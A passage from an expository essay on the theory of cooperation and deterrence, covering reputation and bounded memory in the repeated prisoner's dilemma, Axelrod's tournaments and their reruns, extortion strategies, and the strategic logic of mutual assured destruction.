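If A ever defects after B has cooperated, B learns that A is selfish, and both then defect for the rest of the game. A therefore gains from defecting for only one round. B can cooperate until A first defects and then defect forever. This risks one bad round and, with probability p, brings mutual cooperation in every remaining round. When enough rounds remain, the risk is worth taking for B. A can therefore count on continued cooperation by copying Tit for Tat, and this is worth more to A than the gain from one defection.

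With the payoffs used here, their proof guarantees that a selfish A behaves exactly like Tit for Tat as long as more than 6/p + 2 rounds are left. If p is 10%, this is 62 rounds, so in a 200-round game nobody could tell A from a true Tit for Tat player during the first 138. If p is 1%, it is 602 rounds, and the proof guarantees nothing in a 200-round game. The maximum number of rounds with a defection depends on p but not on the length of the game, so in a long enough game the players cooperate in nearly every round. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are loose. In one of their examples, B is certain that A plays Tit for Tat and would defect only in the last round, but their formula allows for defections in the last ten.

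A's restraint is calculated. It depends on B's suspicion that A might have a built-in limit, and it ends when that suspicion is no longer worth preserving. It can survive even when B knows that A is selfish, if A isn't sure that B knows. A keeps up the disguise, and B pretends to believe it because B also benefits from cooperation. Such arguments fail only if A's selfishness is common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. Doubt about the length of the game can also make cooperation possible. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation In Repeated Games*, showed that an exponentially small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough.

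The result depends on the kind of doubt players have. Kreps and colleagues also consider the suspicion that a player enjoys mutual cooperation. If only one player is suspected of this, both defect throughout. If both are, they can cooperate until the last few rounds, but there is also an equilibrium without long-run cooperation. Someone who enjoys mutual cooperation will still defect if they expect the other player to defect, whereas a Tit for Tat player starts by cooperating and rewards cooperation regardless of what they expect.

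A little irrationality can also support too many outcomes. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that the right kind of doubt about a player's rationality can sustain any outcome the folk theorem allows, and they suggested that one might judge outcomes by the irrationality they need. Benoît and Krishna proved that one kind of doubt, a small chance that a player doesn't care what happens, can sustain all of these outcomes. In *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation*, Guttman built an evolutionary model in which selfish players and Tit for Tat players coexist, so B's suspicion has a basis in the population.

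### Players with limited memory

*Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (Neyman, 1985) keeps the players selfish and fully informed but limits the complexity of their strategies, measured by the number of states in the smallest machine that can play each one. In each state the machine makes a fixed move, and the rival's move determines its next state. Tit for Tat needs two states. Cooperating for 199 rounds and then defecting needs 200, because the machine has to count the rounds. A player with fewer states can't carry out this plan, which starts the unravelling.

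Cooperation can survive even when the players are machines with enough states to count the rounds. According to Neyman's survey *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, for any whole number k and a large enough number of rounds T, if both machines have between the kth root of T and T<sup>k</sup> states, some equilibrium brings the players within 1/k of the payoff from mutual cooperation. In constructions of this kind, the players must remember a complicated pattern of moves to keep each other's cooperation, which leaves them no spare states for counting. Backward induction applies again if the machines grow exponentially with the number of rounds, because the players can then carry out any strategy. People are far from that limit. Neyman notes that the number of possible strategies in a hundred-round prisoner's dilemma has more digits than there are letters in all the world's books.

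An advantage in memory is hard to exploit. The survey includes theorems by Elchanan Ben-Porath on zero-sum games like the one between Holmes and Moriarty. If Holmes has n states, he can repeat a random sequence of choices and still escape about half the time, because a rival with a moderately larger memory can't learn to predict the sequence. For large n, this holds as long as the logarithm of Moriarty's number of states is small compared with n. With more than about 2<sup>n</sup> states, Moriarty can find the pattern and catch Holmes almost every time. Neyman leaves open what happens in between.

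Cooperation is harder to sustain, though, if players prefer simpler machines. In Ariel Rubinstein's *Finite automata play the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (1986), each player maximizes its average payoff and, among machines with the same payoff, prefers the one with the fewest states. Steady cooperation is then impossible even in an infinitely repeated game. If the other player always cooperates, a player never uses the states that punish defection, so it drops them, and the other player can then defect safely.

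### Players who learn from their own payoffs

The players so far know the game and calculate. In *Evolving Aspirations and Cooperation*, Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) studied satisficers, who use much less knowledge and calculation. Each has an aspiration level, a payoff it regards as good enough. A player repeats its last move if the payoff met its aspiration, and otherwise switches with a probability that depends on the shortfall. Aspirations adjust gradually to the payoffs a player has received, and small random shocks occasionally move them. Karandikar and colleagues proved that if aspirations adjust slowly enough and shocks are rare enough, both players cooperate most of the time in the long run.

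If both players aspire to a little less than 3, only mutual cooperation satisfies them both. If one defects and gets 5, the other gets 0 and soon defects as well. Both then get 1, which satisfies neither, and they keep switching until they happen to cooperate at the same time. Mutual defection can also satisfy both if their aspirations have sunk to 1, but a shock that raises either player's aspiration can start a new search, which may end in mutual cooperation.

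Players who settle for good enough need very little information. Stimpson and Goodrich (2003) adapted the rule into a learning algorithm that settles on a satisfactory outcome without knowing the game's payoffs or seeing what others do, and then devised a social dilemma with many players and many possible moves. The long-run result depends on the details of the model. In *Aspirations, adaptive learning and cooperation in repeated games*, Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1994) found that a related model has several possible long-run outcomes and that the starting point may matter.

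The theorem covers two learners of the same kind. Against a rival who always defects, a learner switches between cooperating, which earns 0, and defecting, which earns 1, until its aspiration drops below 1 and defecting satisfies it. The slow adjustment that helps two learners cooperate also lets such a rival exploit a learner for longer.

A patient optimizer who understands the learner would have little reason to exploit it in this way. Suppose both players are cooperating and the learner's aspiration is between 1 and 3. The optimizer gains 2 points by defecting, but the learner may then defect too, and the optimizer would get 1 a round instead of 3 until the learner switches back. If larger shortfalls make switching more likely, the learner is more likely to leave cooperation after a payoff of 0 than to return to it after a payoff of 1, so on average the optimizer loses more than the 2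 points it gained. If the payoff for betrayal were 6 instead of 5, the gain would be 3 and might exceed the loss. Near a known end, the optimizer would defect regardless.

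## Axelrod's tournaments and what later tournaments changed

Most of the results so far assume that a player knows what kind of rival it faces, or at least which kinds are possible. Often it doesn't, and no strategy is best against every rival. Mathieu and Delahaye (2017), in *New Winning Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, point out that the best first move is to defect against a rival that always defects, but to cooperate with one that retaliates permanently. A player has to make that move before it can tell which one it faces. Axelrod therefore held tournaments between computer programs to find a strategy that does well against varied opponents.

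### The two tournaments

*Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) describes Axelrod's first tournament. He invited experts on the game from economics, psychology, sociology, political science and mathematics, and received 14 programs. Each played 200 rounds against every other program, against a copy of itself and against a program that chose at random. The payoffs were the ones used here, so steady mutual cooperation earned each player 600 points a match and steady mutual defection earned 200. Axelrod ranked the programs by total points, not by matches won.

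Tit for Tat, the simplest program, won with an average of 504 points a match. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto had submitted it. A program by Tideman and Chieruzzi came second with 500, and the random program came last with 276. Axelrod called a program nice if it was never the first to defect. By his count, the top eight programs were all nice and the other seven were not. The eighth program averaged 472 points and the ninth only 401.

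Axelrod then circulated the results and asked for new entries. According to *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod 1984), he received 62 from six countries, mostly from computer hobbyists, several of whom tried to improve on Tit for Tat. Axelrod (1980) stressed in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that these entrants could learn from the mistakes of the first tournament. They could no longer plan for a known last round, because he drew the match lengths at random, with a 0.346% chance of ending after each round. That corresponds to a δ of about 0.997, far above the 2/3 that Tit for Tat needs to deter a selfish rival. Every pair played five matches, averaging 151 rounds. Rapoport resubmitted Tit for Tat, which won again.

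Axelrod attributed this success to five properties. Tit for Tat is nice, so it is never the first to defect. It is provocable, answering a defection at once, which discourages rivals from trying another. It is forgiving, so one defection need not ruin the rest of the match. It is not envious, so it does not try to outscore its partner. And it is simple enough for the other player to see the benefit of cooperating with it.

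### How a strategy that never wins a match can come first

Tit for Tat can never outscore its partner. Here it plays six rounds against an opponent that defects now and then.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Opponent's move** | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | |
| **Tit for Tat's move** | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | |
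| **Opponent's points** | 3 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 17 |
| **Tit for Tat's points** | 3 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 12 |

Tit for Tat falls 5 points behind whenever the opponent starts defecting and catches up when the opponent cooperates again, so it is always either level or 5 points behind. In this example, it would catch up in a seventh round, making the score 17 each. In the first tournament it drew with seven of the other 14 programs and lost to seven, never by more than 5 points.

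A strategy can finish with the highest total score without winning a match. Suppose two copies of Tit for Tat and two players who always defect all play one another in matches of 200 rounds. Each defector beats both copies of Tit for Tat by 204 to 199 and draws 200–200 with the other defector, for a total of 608. Each Tit for Tat loses to both defectors but scores 600 against the other copy, for a total of 998.

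Johann Joss entered a program in the first tournament that tried to improve on Tit for Tat by getting ahead. It copied the other player's last move, except that it defected about one time in ten after the other had cooperated. Against Tit for Tat, the first such defection sets off alternating retaliation, and a later one locks both into mutual defection. Joss's program won that match 230 to 225, when steady cooperation would have given each program 600. It beat 12 of its 14 opponents in this way, more than any other program, but finished twelfth overall.

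### How much depended on the rules

*Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) uses the match scores from the first tournament to work out who would have won under other rules. (This is Amnon Rapoport, not the Anatol Rapoport who entered Tit for Tat.) In the main alternative, the 15 programs split into three groups of five, and the three group winners play a final. Across all 756,756 ways of drawing the groups, Tit for Tat reached the final in 42%, more often than any other program, but won only 11%. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30%, and the program that came sixth in the actual tournament won 25%.

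That weakens the claim that Tit for Tat is the best strategy, but it does less to weaken the claim that niceness pays, since the eight nice programs won 99.7% of these tournaments. Small margins also decided the finals. Against one another, the eight nice programs differ by at most 5 points in totals of about 4,800. The scores of the two most frequent winners fit programs that cooperate for 198 rounds and then defect in the last two. Against Tit for Tat, such a program earns 600 points and Tit for Tat earns 595. The second tournament had already removed that opportunity by hiding the length of the matches.

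Tit for Tat also owed its win to two programs that Axelrod called kingmakers because they largely settled the order among the nice ones. Against one of them, by Graaskamp, Tit for Tat scored 597 points and Tideman and Chieruzzi's program only 310. Tit for Tat finished just 61 points ahead of that rival over all 15 matches, so it would have come second without Graaskamp's entry. Reciprocity misses points against an opponent that doesn't respond to anything, and Tit for Tat scored only 441 against the random program, while Tideman and Chieruzzi's program scored 573.

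Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by matches won, as most sports do. Tit for Tat then comes last, and the ranking is essentially unrelated to the ranking by points, with a correlation of −0.10. (They credit Feld's program with the most wins, but the match scores they reprint give it 10 and Joss's 12.) In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs, the correlation was −0.45, so programs that won more matches tended to earn fewer points. Ranking by wins is a weaker objection than it looks, because the game is zero-sum anyway for players who care only about their lead.

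Their point about payoffs seems stronger. In Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah's experiments with people in the 1960s, cooperation ranged from 27% to 77% across seven versions of the prisoner's dilemma. It was lowest when a lone defector won 50 and the victim lost 50, while each player won only 1 for mutual cooperation and lost only 1 for mutual defection. With those payoffs, Tit for Tat deters a selfish rival only if δ is at least 0.96. Rapoport and colleagues suspect that it would not win a tournament in which a betrayed player lost even more, though they didn't run one. They cite simulations by Kretz in which different payoffs produced different winners.

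### Running the second tournament again

The code for the first tournament has not survived, but the Fortran programs from the second have. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got them working again and ran the whole tournament 25,000 times, because some programs make random choices and Axelrod's result was only one possible outcome. Tit for Tat won about 63% of the runs, so it was likely but not certain to win in 1980. A program by Otto Borufsen, which came third in 1980, won about 31%. On average, Tit for Tat earned 2.878 points a round and Borufsen's program 2.861.

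Danny Champion's program had the largest change in rank near the top, falling from second place to twelfth. Knight and colleagues found that its code never reset a count of the opponent's cooperative moves, so the count could carry over from one match to the next. They corrected the error but can't tell whether it affected the original result.

The programs cooperated in 75% of all rounds, probably because many entrants had read about the first tournament and designed programs that get along with Tit for Tat. To find out how much this helped Tit for Tat, Knight and colleagues added newcomers from a library of 209 later strategies, in every possible combination of up to four, which made almost 79 million tournaments. Tit for Tat won 85% of those with one newcomer, 72% with two, 61% with three and 75% with four. These shares aren't comparable with the 63%, since the scores behind them are averages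 over 250 repetitions, which removes most of the luck. They do suggest that a few new rivals were not enough to unseat Tit for Tat.

When all 272 strategies in the enlarged field played one another, Tit for Tat came 57th. Eleven of the top fifteen places went to strategies that a computer had trained for the purpose. The best of the 1980 entrants was Borufsen's, in 16th place. It normally plays much like Tit for Tat, but it can break out of mutual defection and alternating retaliation. Every 25 rounds it also checks how often the opponent has cooperated, and it switches to defecting if the opponent seems random or mostly hostile. These precautions gained it little in 1980 but helped it considerably in the larger field. In a 2025 post about the paper, also titled *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight writes of Axelrod's field: "Generalising from that tournament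 is a mistake."

### Noise

Axelrod's tournaments carried out every move as the program chose it. In real contests a player may make the wrong move by mistake, or its rival may misread what it did, and Tit for Tat handles this badly. If 1% of moves go wrong, two Tit for Tat players make their first mistake after about 50 rounds on average. They then take turns exploiting each other, for an average of 2.5 points a round each instead of 3. The next mistake is as likely to lead to mutual defection as to restore cooperation. In a long match they average 2.25 points a round, the same as if they tossed coins to choose their moves, however rare the mistakes are.

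Generous Tit for Tat repairs the damage by ignoring some defections at random. If both players ignore one defection in three, the retaliation after a mistake lasts two rounds on average. Forgiving more often would make defection profitable. A player who defects once gains 2 points immediately and loses 3 in the next round if the other retaliates, so the chance of retaliation must be at least two in three to remove the profit.

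When Knight and colleagues reran the second tournament with 1% noise, cooperation fell from 75% to 65% of moves and Tit for Tat dropped to 28th of 63. The winner, a program that had come 47th in 1980, cooperated in 61% of rounds, slightly less than the average for the field, while Tit for Tat cooperated in 70%. Champion's program fell to 44th, and Borufsen's stayed in the top ten. When all 272 strategies played, the best of the 1980 entrants came fifth at 1% noise and third at 5%, so some of the more elaborate programs had been better than their original ranks implied. The comparison is a little unfair to the other programs because, as Knight and colleagues say, many contestants would have built in some way of handling errors if they had known to expect them.

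### Extortion

Tit for Tat never outscores its partner in a match. In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that a player who looks only at the previous round can enforce a fixed linear relation between its own average payoff and its opponent's, whatever the opponent does. Strategies that do this are called zero-determinant strategies, after a step in the proof. The extortionate ones can outscore an opponent because they fix the relation so that most of any gain above the payoff for mutual defection goes to the player using them.

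Let *x* be the extortioner's average payoff per round in a long match and *y* its partner's. An extortioner that demands three times its partner's gain enforces

*x* − 1 = 3(*y* − 1).

One strategy that does so starts with cooperation and then follows these rules:

- After mutual cooperation, it cooperates with probability 11/13.
- If it cooperated and its partner defected, it cooperates with probability 1/2.
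- If it defected and its partner cooperated, it cooperates with probability 7/26.
- After mutual defection, it never cooperates.

The proof needs only some bookkeeping. Let *a* be the share of rounds in which both cooperate, *b* the share in which only the partner defects, and *c* the share in which only the extortioner defects. In a long match the extortioner must switch from cooperating to defecting as often as it switches back. It stops cooperating with probability 2/13 after a round of the first kind and 1/2 after the second, and it resumes with probability 7/26 after the third. So 2*a*/13 + *b*/2 = 7*c*/26, or

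4*a* + 13*b* = 7*c*.

Above the mutual-defection payoff of 1, the extortioner earns *x* − 1 = 2*a* − *b* + 4*c* and the partner earns *y* − 1 = 2*a* + 4*b* − *c*. Subtracting three times the partner's gain from the extortioner's leaves −4*a* − 13*b* + 7*c*, which is zero. The partner's moves affect *a*, *b* and *c*, but the result is always zero.

If the partner always cooperates, *b* is zero and *a* and *c* add up to 1, so the extortioner cooperates in 7 rounds out of 11 and defects in 4. It averages 41/11, or 3.73 points a round, and its partner gets 21/11, or 1.91. In a match of 200 rounds that is roughly 745 points to 382. Under this relation the partner's own payoff is highest when it cooperates every time, so a selfish partner who can't change the extortioner's strategy would submit and accept a quarter of the joint gain over mutual defection.

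Few of the programs in a tournament give in to an extortioner. The table gives long-run averages against the same extortioner for a player who always cooperates, for Tit for Tat, and for a generous zero-determinant strategy called ZD-GTFT-2. The generous strategy reverses the extortioner's terms, so if the two players fall short of the 3 points for mutual cooperation, it loses twice as much as its partner.

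| Row player's points per round | Against always cooperate | Against Tit for Tat | Against the generous strategy | Against the extortioner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Always cooperate** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.91 |
| **Tit for Tat** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **Generous strategy** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.4 |
| **Extortioner** | 3.73 | 1 | 2.2 | 1 |

In a long match, Tit for Tat and its partner average the same payoff, and the only equal payoffs that fit the extortioner's relation are 1 and 1. Tit for Tat and the extortioner lock into mutual defection after about ten rounds on average. Two extortioners also end up with 1 each, because each demands three times the other's gain above 1.

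The extortioner scores at least as much as each opponent in its row, but it has the lowest payoffs in three of the four columns. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found the same pattern in a tournament with 176 strategies. Two extortionate strategies beat about 146 and 151 of their 175 opponents, and the strategy that always defects beat about 162. None of the 15 strategies that won the most matches was among the 15 highest scorers. Mathieu and Delahaye also observe that it is fairly easy to beat any opponent but harder to score points.

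In an evolving population, where strategies that score well become more common, extortion scores worse as it spreads. Extortioners can invade a population of unconditional cooperators because they earn 3.73 points while the cooperators earn 3 from one another. But as extortioners spread, they meet one another more often and earn only 1 point, while a cooperator who meets an extortioner earns 1.91. With only these two types, the extortioners stop spreading when they make up 4/9 of the population. They can't invade a population of Tit for Tat players, where they would earn 1 point, or one of generous players, where they would earn 2.2, because the natives of both populations earn 3.

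Mathieu and Delahaye simulated such populations with many more strategies. Among 30 strategies, only one of the several of Press and Dyson's kind made the top ten. It was an "equalizer", which fixes its opponent's payoff without demanding a larger share for itself. Like extortion, always defecting failed in an evolving population. It won a round-robin among all 32 strategies that consider only the previous round, but died out when the population could evolve, because the players it exploited disappeared first.

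Generous strategies, by contrast, have done well. When Knight and colleagues added the strategies from a 2012 tournament by Stewart and Plotkin to Axelrod's second field, ZD-GTFT-2 came first with 2.834 points a round. Borufsen's program was second, Generous Tit for Tat third and Tit for Tat fourth. ZD-GTFT-2 loses to the extortioner, earning 1.4 points a round to its 2.2, but does well overall because most of its opponents are willing to cooperate.

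### How much ambition pays

Harper and colleagues trained strategies solely to score as many points as possible. They started with simple templates, such as a table that prescribes a move for each combination of recent moves. For most templates, a computer generated 40 versions, played them against the library of strategies, kept the ten that scored best, altered these slightly and repeated the process for 500 generations. The trained strategies took the first eleven places out of 176, led by one that averaged 2.955 points a round. Tit for Tat didn't win any of the 50,000 repetitions.

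The best of them never defected first. They cooperated steadily with other strong players and exploited weak ones that defected and then tolerated the response. One of the simplest trained strategies remembers only the last round. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation and retaliates 48% of the time after a betrayal. If it has just defected against a cooperator, it keeps defecting, whereas Tit for Tat returns to cooperating. Against an opponent that defects once and then always cooperates, Tit for Tat retaliates once and returns to 3 points a round. The trained strategy has a 48% chance of retaliating, and if it does, it collects 5 points in every remaining round.

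The trained strategies had an advantage because they had practised against many of the opponents they later met. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran a broader test in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, with 45,600 tournaments among random fields of 3 to 195 strategies. Some tournaments had noise, and some had matches that could end after any round. Several trained strategies still did very well, but no strategy did well in every setting. Where matches were likely to be short, strategies that often defected could win, as the role of δ would suggest.

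Their advice revises Axelrod's. They recommend being nice if there is little noise or the matches are long, retaliating readily in short matches and being generous in noisy ones. They think cleverness is fine. Where Axelrod warned against envy, they say to "be a little bit envious". By this they mean acting somewhat like an extortioner but much less consistently, as tournament winners did. Extortioners try to exploit everyone, so they can't settle into cooperation with strong players.

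Glynatsi and colleagues also found that winners usually cooperated about as often as the average player in their tournament. This finding is hard to apply because a player can't know the average in advance, and one that responds to its opponents, as Tit for Tat does, will end up near it anyway. The analysis also compares strategies that people happened to write or train, so it can't establish that making a given strategy slightly more envious would improve its score.

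The reward for exploitation was fairly small. In Harper and colleagues' tournament, the winner scored only 4% more than the 15th-placed Omega Tit for Tat, a hand-written variant that can break out of cycles of retaliation. Players gained more by cooperating with willing partners and by not letting hostile players exploit them.

Training rewarded only points, so the restraint it produced is calculated. Harper and colleagues suggest that training didn't lead to extortion partly because several of the training opponents retaliate harshly. Those opponents may also explain why the trained strategies don't exploit players who always cooperate, since a player can tell the two apart only by defecting first. In a match of 200 rounds, defecting throughout gains 400 points over mutual cooperation against someone who always cooperates and loses 396 against someone who retaliates permanently. This gamble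 therefore pays only if the field contains at least about as many unconditional cooperators as permanent retaliators. In the tournaments, players who never retaliated were safe largely because they looked like retaliators until someone defected against them.

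## Mutual assured destruction: when more force stops adding advantage

Unlike a defection in Axelrod's tournaments, a nuclear attack might prevent retaliation by destroying the victim's weapons. Deterrence between nuclear states therefore depends on how much each could still destroy after being attacked. Strategists call the ability to retaliate devastatingly even then a second-strike capability, and under mutual assured destruction (MAD) both sides have it. American officials spoke of "assured destruction", and Air & Space Forces Magazine credits Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute with adding "mutual" to produce the acronym as a criticism of the policy.

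Leitenberg (2026) points out that large cities can't move and their number hardly changes, so without effective defences it is fairly easy to work out how many weapons would destroy them. Burr (2023) describes an official American study from 1958, which estimated that a Soviet attack with 553 nuclear weapons would kill 50 million of 179 million Americans. If enough of the victim's weapons survive to do comparable damage in return, the attacker loses far more than it could gain. Neither side then has a reason to strike first, even if it has unlimited aims and would be glad to see the other disappear. As in the game of chicken, this restraint doesn't depend on repeated play. More weapons then add little, since they don't protect their owner's cities.

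### What survives a first strike

Suppose a country keeps 400 launchers in separate silos. An attacker fires one missile at each, and each missile has an 80% chance of destroying its target. On average, 80 launchers survive. The table shows how this number changes if the attacker fires more missiles, or if the country puts its launchers in pairs or moves 100 of them to submarines that the attacker can't find.

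| Launchers left out of 400 | Attacker fires 400 | Attacker fires 800 | Attacker fires 1,200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Two at each of 200 sites** | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| **One at each of 400 sites** | 80 | 16 | 3 |
| **One at each of 300 sites, 100 at sea** | 144 | 106 | 100 |

Dispersal forces the attacker to use more missiles for the same result. If the launchers are in pairs, the attacker needs only 400 missiles to do what would otherwise take 800. Hiding launchers at sea protects them from any number of missiles aimed at silos. The attacker's first 800 missiles destroy nearly all the launchers it can find, and the next 400 achieve almost nothing.

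Hiding missiles in submarines cost more than keeping them in silos. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, compared the two in a 1966 budget paper, the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*. Over ten years, a thousand pounds of payload cost $4.5 million on Minuteman missiles in silos and $14.2 million on Polaris missiles in submarines. After a heavy Soviet attack, each thousand pounds of surviving payload would have cost $62 million on Minuteman and $31.8 million on Polaris. After a light attack, Minuteman would still have been far cheaper, at $6.9 million. The best mixture therefore depended on how heavy an attack the planners expected, and a country that wanted only the most warheads for its money would have put its missiles in silos.

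Large numbers can also protect a force. Schelling considers a country that needs 100 of its missiles to survive an attack, when each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying its target. If the country has 200 missiles, the attacker needs slightly more than 200. If it has 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it has 800, more than 2,400. Schelling concluded that a treaty with a low ceiling on missiles could be more dangerous than one with a high ceiling, because a small amount of cheating would matter more.

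This arithmetic assumes that each missile carries one warhead. In his memorandum, McNamara considered an unlikely but possible threat in which the Soviet Union had 150 large missiles by 1973, each with six accurate warheads. Those 900 warheads would have been almost enough to aim one at each of the 1,000 Minuteman silos. When one missile can destroy several silos, adding more silos protects a force much less.

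### Why the balance is not automatic

In the late 1950s, many Western commentators thought nuclear war had become nearly impossible simply because both sides had nuclear weapons. Wohlstetter (1958), a strategist at the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force, disagreed in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. He mainly criticized the habit of comparing the two sides' total forces, because deterrence depends on the ability to strike back after being attacked.

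The journalist Richard Rovere had written that attacking America would be folly even if the Soviet Union had 10,000 warheads and missiles and America had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that the ten bombs would probably never reach their targets. Even if the bombers stood at ten separate points in very strong shelters, he estimated that each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack directed at it.

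Survival is also only one of six hurdles in Wohlstetter's account. A retaliatory force must be affordable and safe to operate in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past air defences and destroy its targets despite any shelters. If four in five weapons clear each of the last four hurdles, the 80 launchers that survive in the example above deliver only 33 warheads. Shelters could make the last hurdle much harder. He estimated that five half-megaton weapons could kill half the people in an unsheltered city of 900,000, but that it would take about 60 if they had good shelters and possibly more than 1,000 if the shelters were deep in rock.

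He also doubted that every government would find the damage unacceptable. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered. If its leaders at some point faced defeat in a smaller war, a revolt spreading from their satellite states or what they took to be an imminent American attack, striking first could look like the smaller risk.

Wohlstetter warned that the United States might be unable to deter an attack at critical moments in the 1960s, but his forecast was too gloomy. McNamara's figures for 1966 show 934 American intercontinental missiles against 310 to 364 Soviet ones, and McNamara judged that American forces could survive a well-coordinated surprise attack and still retaliate. The danger may still have been real, because by then the United States had put its missiles in hardened silos and submarines, much as Wohlstetter's argument implied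 it should.

### The fear of being second

Vulnerable forces can cause a war that neither side wants. Schelling compares the problem to a householder and a burglar who meet at night, each holding a gun. Both may want the burglar just to leave, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to.

Schelling turned this into a game. Suppose that each side values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at *h*, suffering one at −*h* and a simultaneous attack at 0. Let *h* be less than 1, so that both prefer peace even to a successful attack. There is nevertheless some probability *P* that the other side will attack anyway, through accident, misjudgment or madness. A side that holds back gets 1 with probability 1 − *P* and −*h* with probability *P*. A side that attacks gets *h* if the other holds back and 0 if it doesn't. Holding back is therefore better if

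(1 − *P*) − *hP* > *h*(1 − *P*),

which simplifies to *P* < 1 − *h*.

If a surprise attack is worth half as much as peace, each side will tolerate up to a 50% chance, *P*, that the other attacks for no good reason. If it is worth 95% as much, a chance of just over 5% makes attacking the better choice. Schelling had wanted to know whether the two sides' fears would feed on each other and gradually raise the risk of war, but in this model they don't. While *P* is below the threshold for both sides, war occurs only through accident or madness. If either side's *P* rises above it, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first, foreseeing this, attacks too.

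Survivable forces reduce *h*, so each side can tolerate more doubt about the other and has less need to react at once to a warning that may be false. The model also implies that a country can gain by reducing its own ability to attack by surprise, or by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. Schelling compares this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

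By this reasoning, a missile accurate enough to destroy the enemy's missiles is more dangerous than one that can only kill civilians, because only the accurate one gives its owner a reason to shoot first. An agreement against surprise attack should therefore protect the weapons aimed at cities and leave the cities exposed.

### How much destruction is enough

McNamara's department had to decide how much damage retaliation must inflict. His December 1964 memorandum, held by the National Security Archive, suggested a loss of 55 million people and more than two-thirds of Soviet industry. The standard later fell to 20–25% of the population and half of industry. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, which draws on a book by the former officials Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, the standard was a judgment that McNamara made and the president and Congress accepted. Nobody had derived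 it from evidence about what would deter Soviet leaders.

Pentagon analysts did calculate what it would take to meet the standard.

| One-megaton warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **100** | 15% (about 37 million people) | 59% |
| **200** | 21% | 72% |

The second hundred warheads kill about 15 million more people, less than half as many as the first hundred, and destroy another 13% of industry. Beyond 200, according to the State Department, the returns diminish sharply compared with the expense. This is probably because the first warheads fall on the largest cities, and each later one hits a smaller target or a place already in ruins.

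In his September 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, averaging more than a megaton each, and that 400 of them would destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. His analysts' estimate of the industrial damage from just 100 warheads was higher, so these numbers are rough. By either estimate, the force on alert was several times larger than the standard required.

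Part of the excess was insurance against a Soviet first strike or better Soviet defences, and part was politics. Arms Control Wonk (2011) quotes McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, who wrote that McNamara chose 1,000 Minuteman missiles because Congress would find the number "acceptably large". McNamara could not have shown that it was strategically necessary. The Air Force wanted between 2,400 and 10,000. Compared with those requests, the criterion of assured destruction was a restraint because it gave McNamara an argument for stopping.

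The Pentagon also expected the destruction to be mutual. McNamara's memorandum estimates that if the United States struck first in 1971, the Soviet Union could still kill 28% of Americans. The memorandum rejects the goal of keeping American deaths very low against any Soviet attack as very expensive and probably infeasible.

### A threat too terrible to carry out

A second-strike force would more clearly deter an attack on its owner than a smaller act of aggression. Suppose a challenger wants to seize a foreign city that a nuclear state has promised to defend. All-out war would destroy the defender too, so its threat to start one over the city is hard to believe.

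Schelling's solution is to threaten a risk of war. Suppose that each side would lose 1,000 points in an all-out war, and that the city is worth 50 points to the defender and 20 to the challenger. The defender would never accept a loss of 1,000 points to save 50. But if it responds by creating a 3% chance of all-out war, each side's expected loss is 30 points. The defender would rather run that risk than lose the city, while the challenger would rather give up the city. Any risk between 2% and 5% has the same effect. The threat is credible because it is smaller than a threat of certain war, even though both sides would suffer equally if war came.

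Schelling argues that the final decision must be partly outside the threatener's control. A government that says it may or may not retaliate, as it sees fit, invites its rival to guess that it won't. The risk has to come from false alarms, misunderstandings, delegated authority or the confusion of governments in a crisis. He describes the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper toward the bottom, and on which a person can slip despite trying hard not to. Someone who threatens to drown both people in a rowing boat may not be believed, but will be taken more seriously after starting to rock it.

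In the purest version of a threat that risks war, a government sets up a box with a roulette wheel that spins every day and starts a total war if a certain number comes up. The government can't stop the box until the rival complies. The threat has to work quickly because the risk accumulates, and a 1% risk each week adds up to about 10% after ten weeks and 41% after a year. If the government has misjudged its rival, a one-in-twenty risk of war still leaves it a 95% chance of escaping, while a threat of certain war leaves it none.

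The weakness of this approach is that it favors the side that cares more or seems more reckless, which may be the challenger. If the city were worth 80 points to the challenger, it would accept any risk that the defender would accept. Neither side knows exactly what the city is worth to the other, so both may raise the risk to find out. Schelling also notes that troops in a limited war can deter a larger enemy even if they have no prospect of winning, because their presence raises the chance of escalation. But this works only if the risk is real, and over twenty crises with a 3% risk each, the chance of at least one all-out war is 46%.

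### Restraint in use

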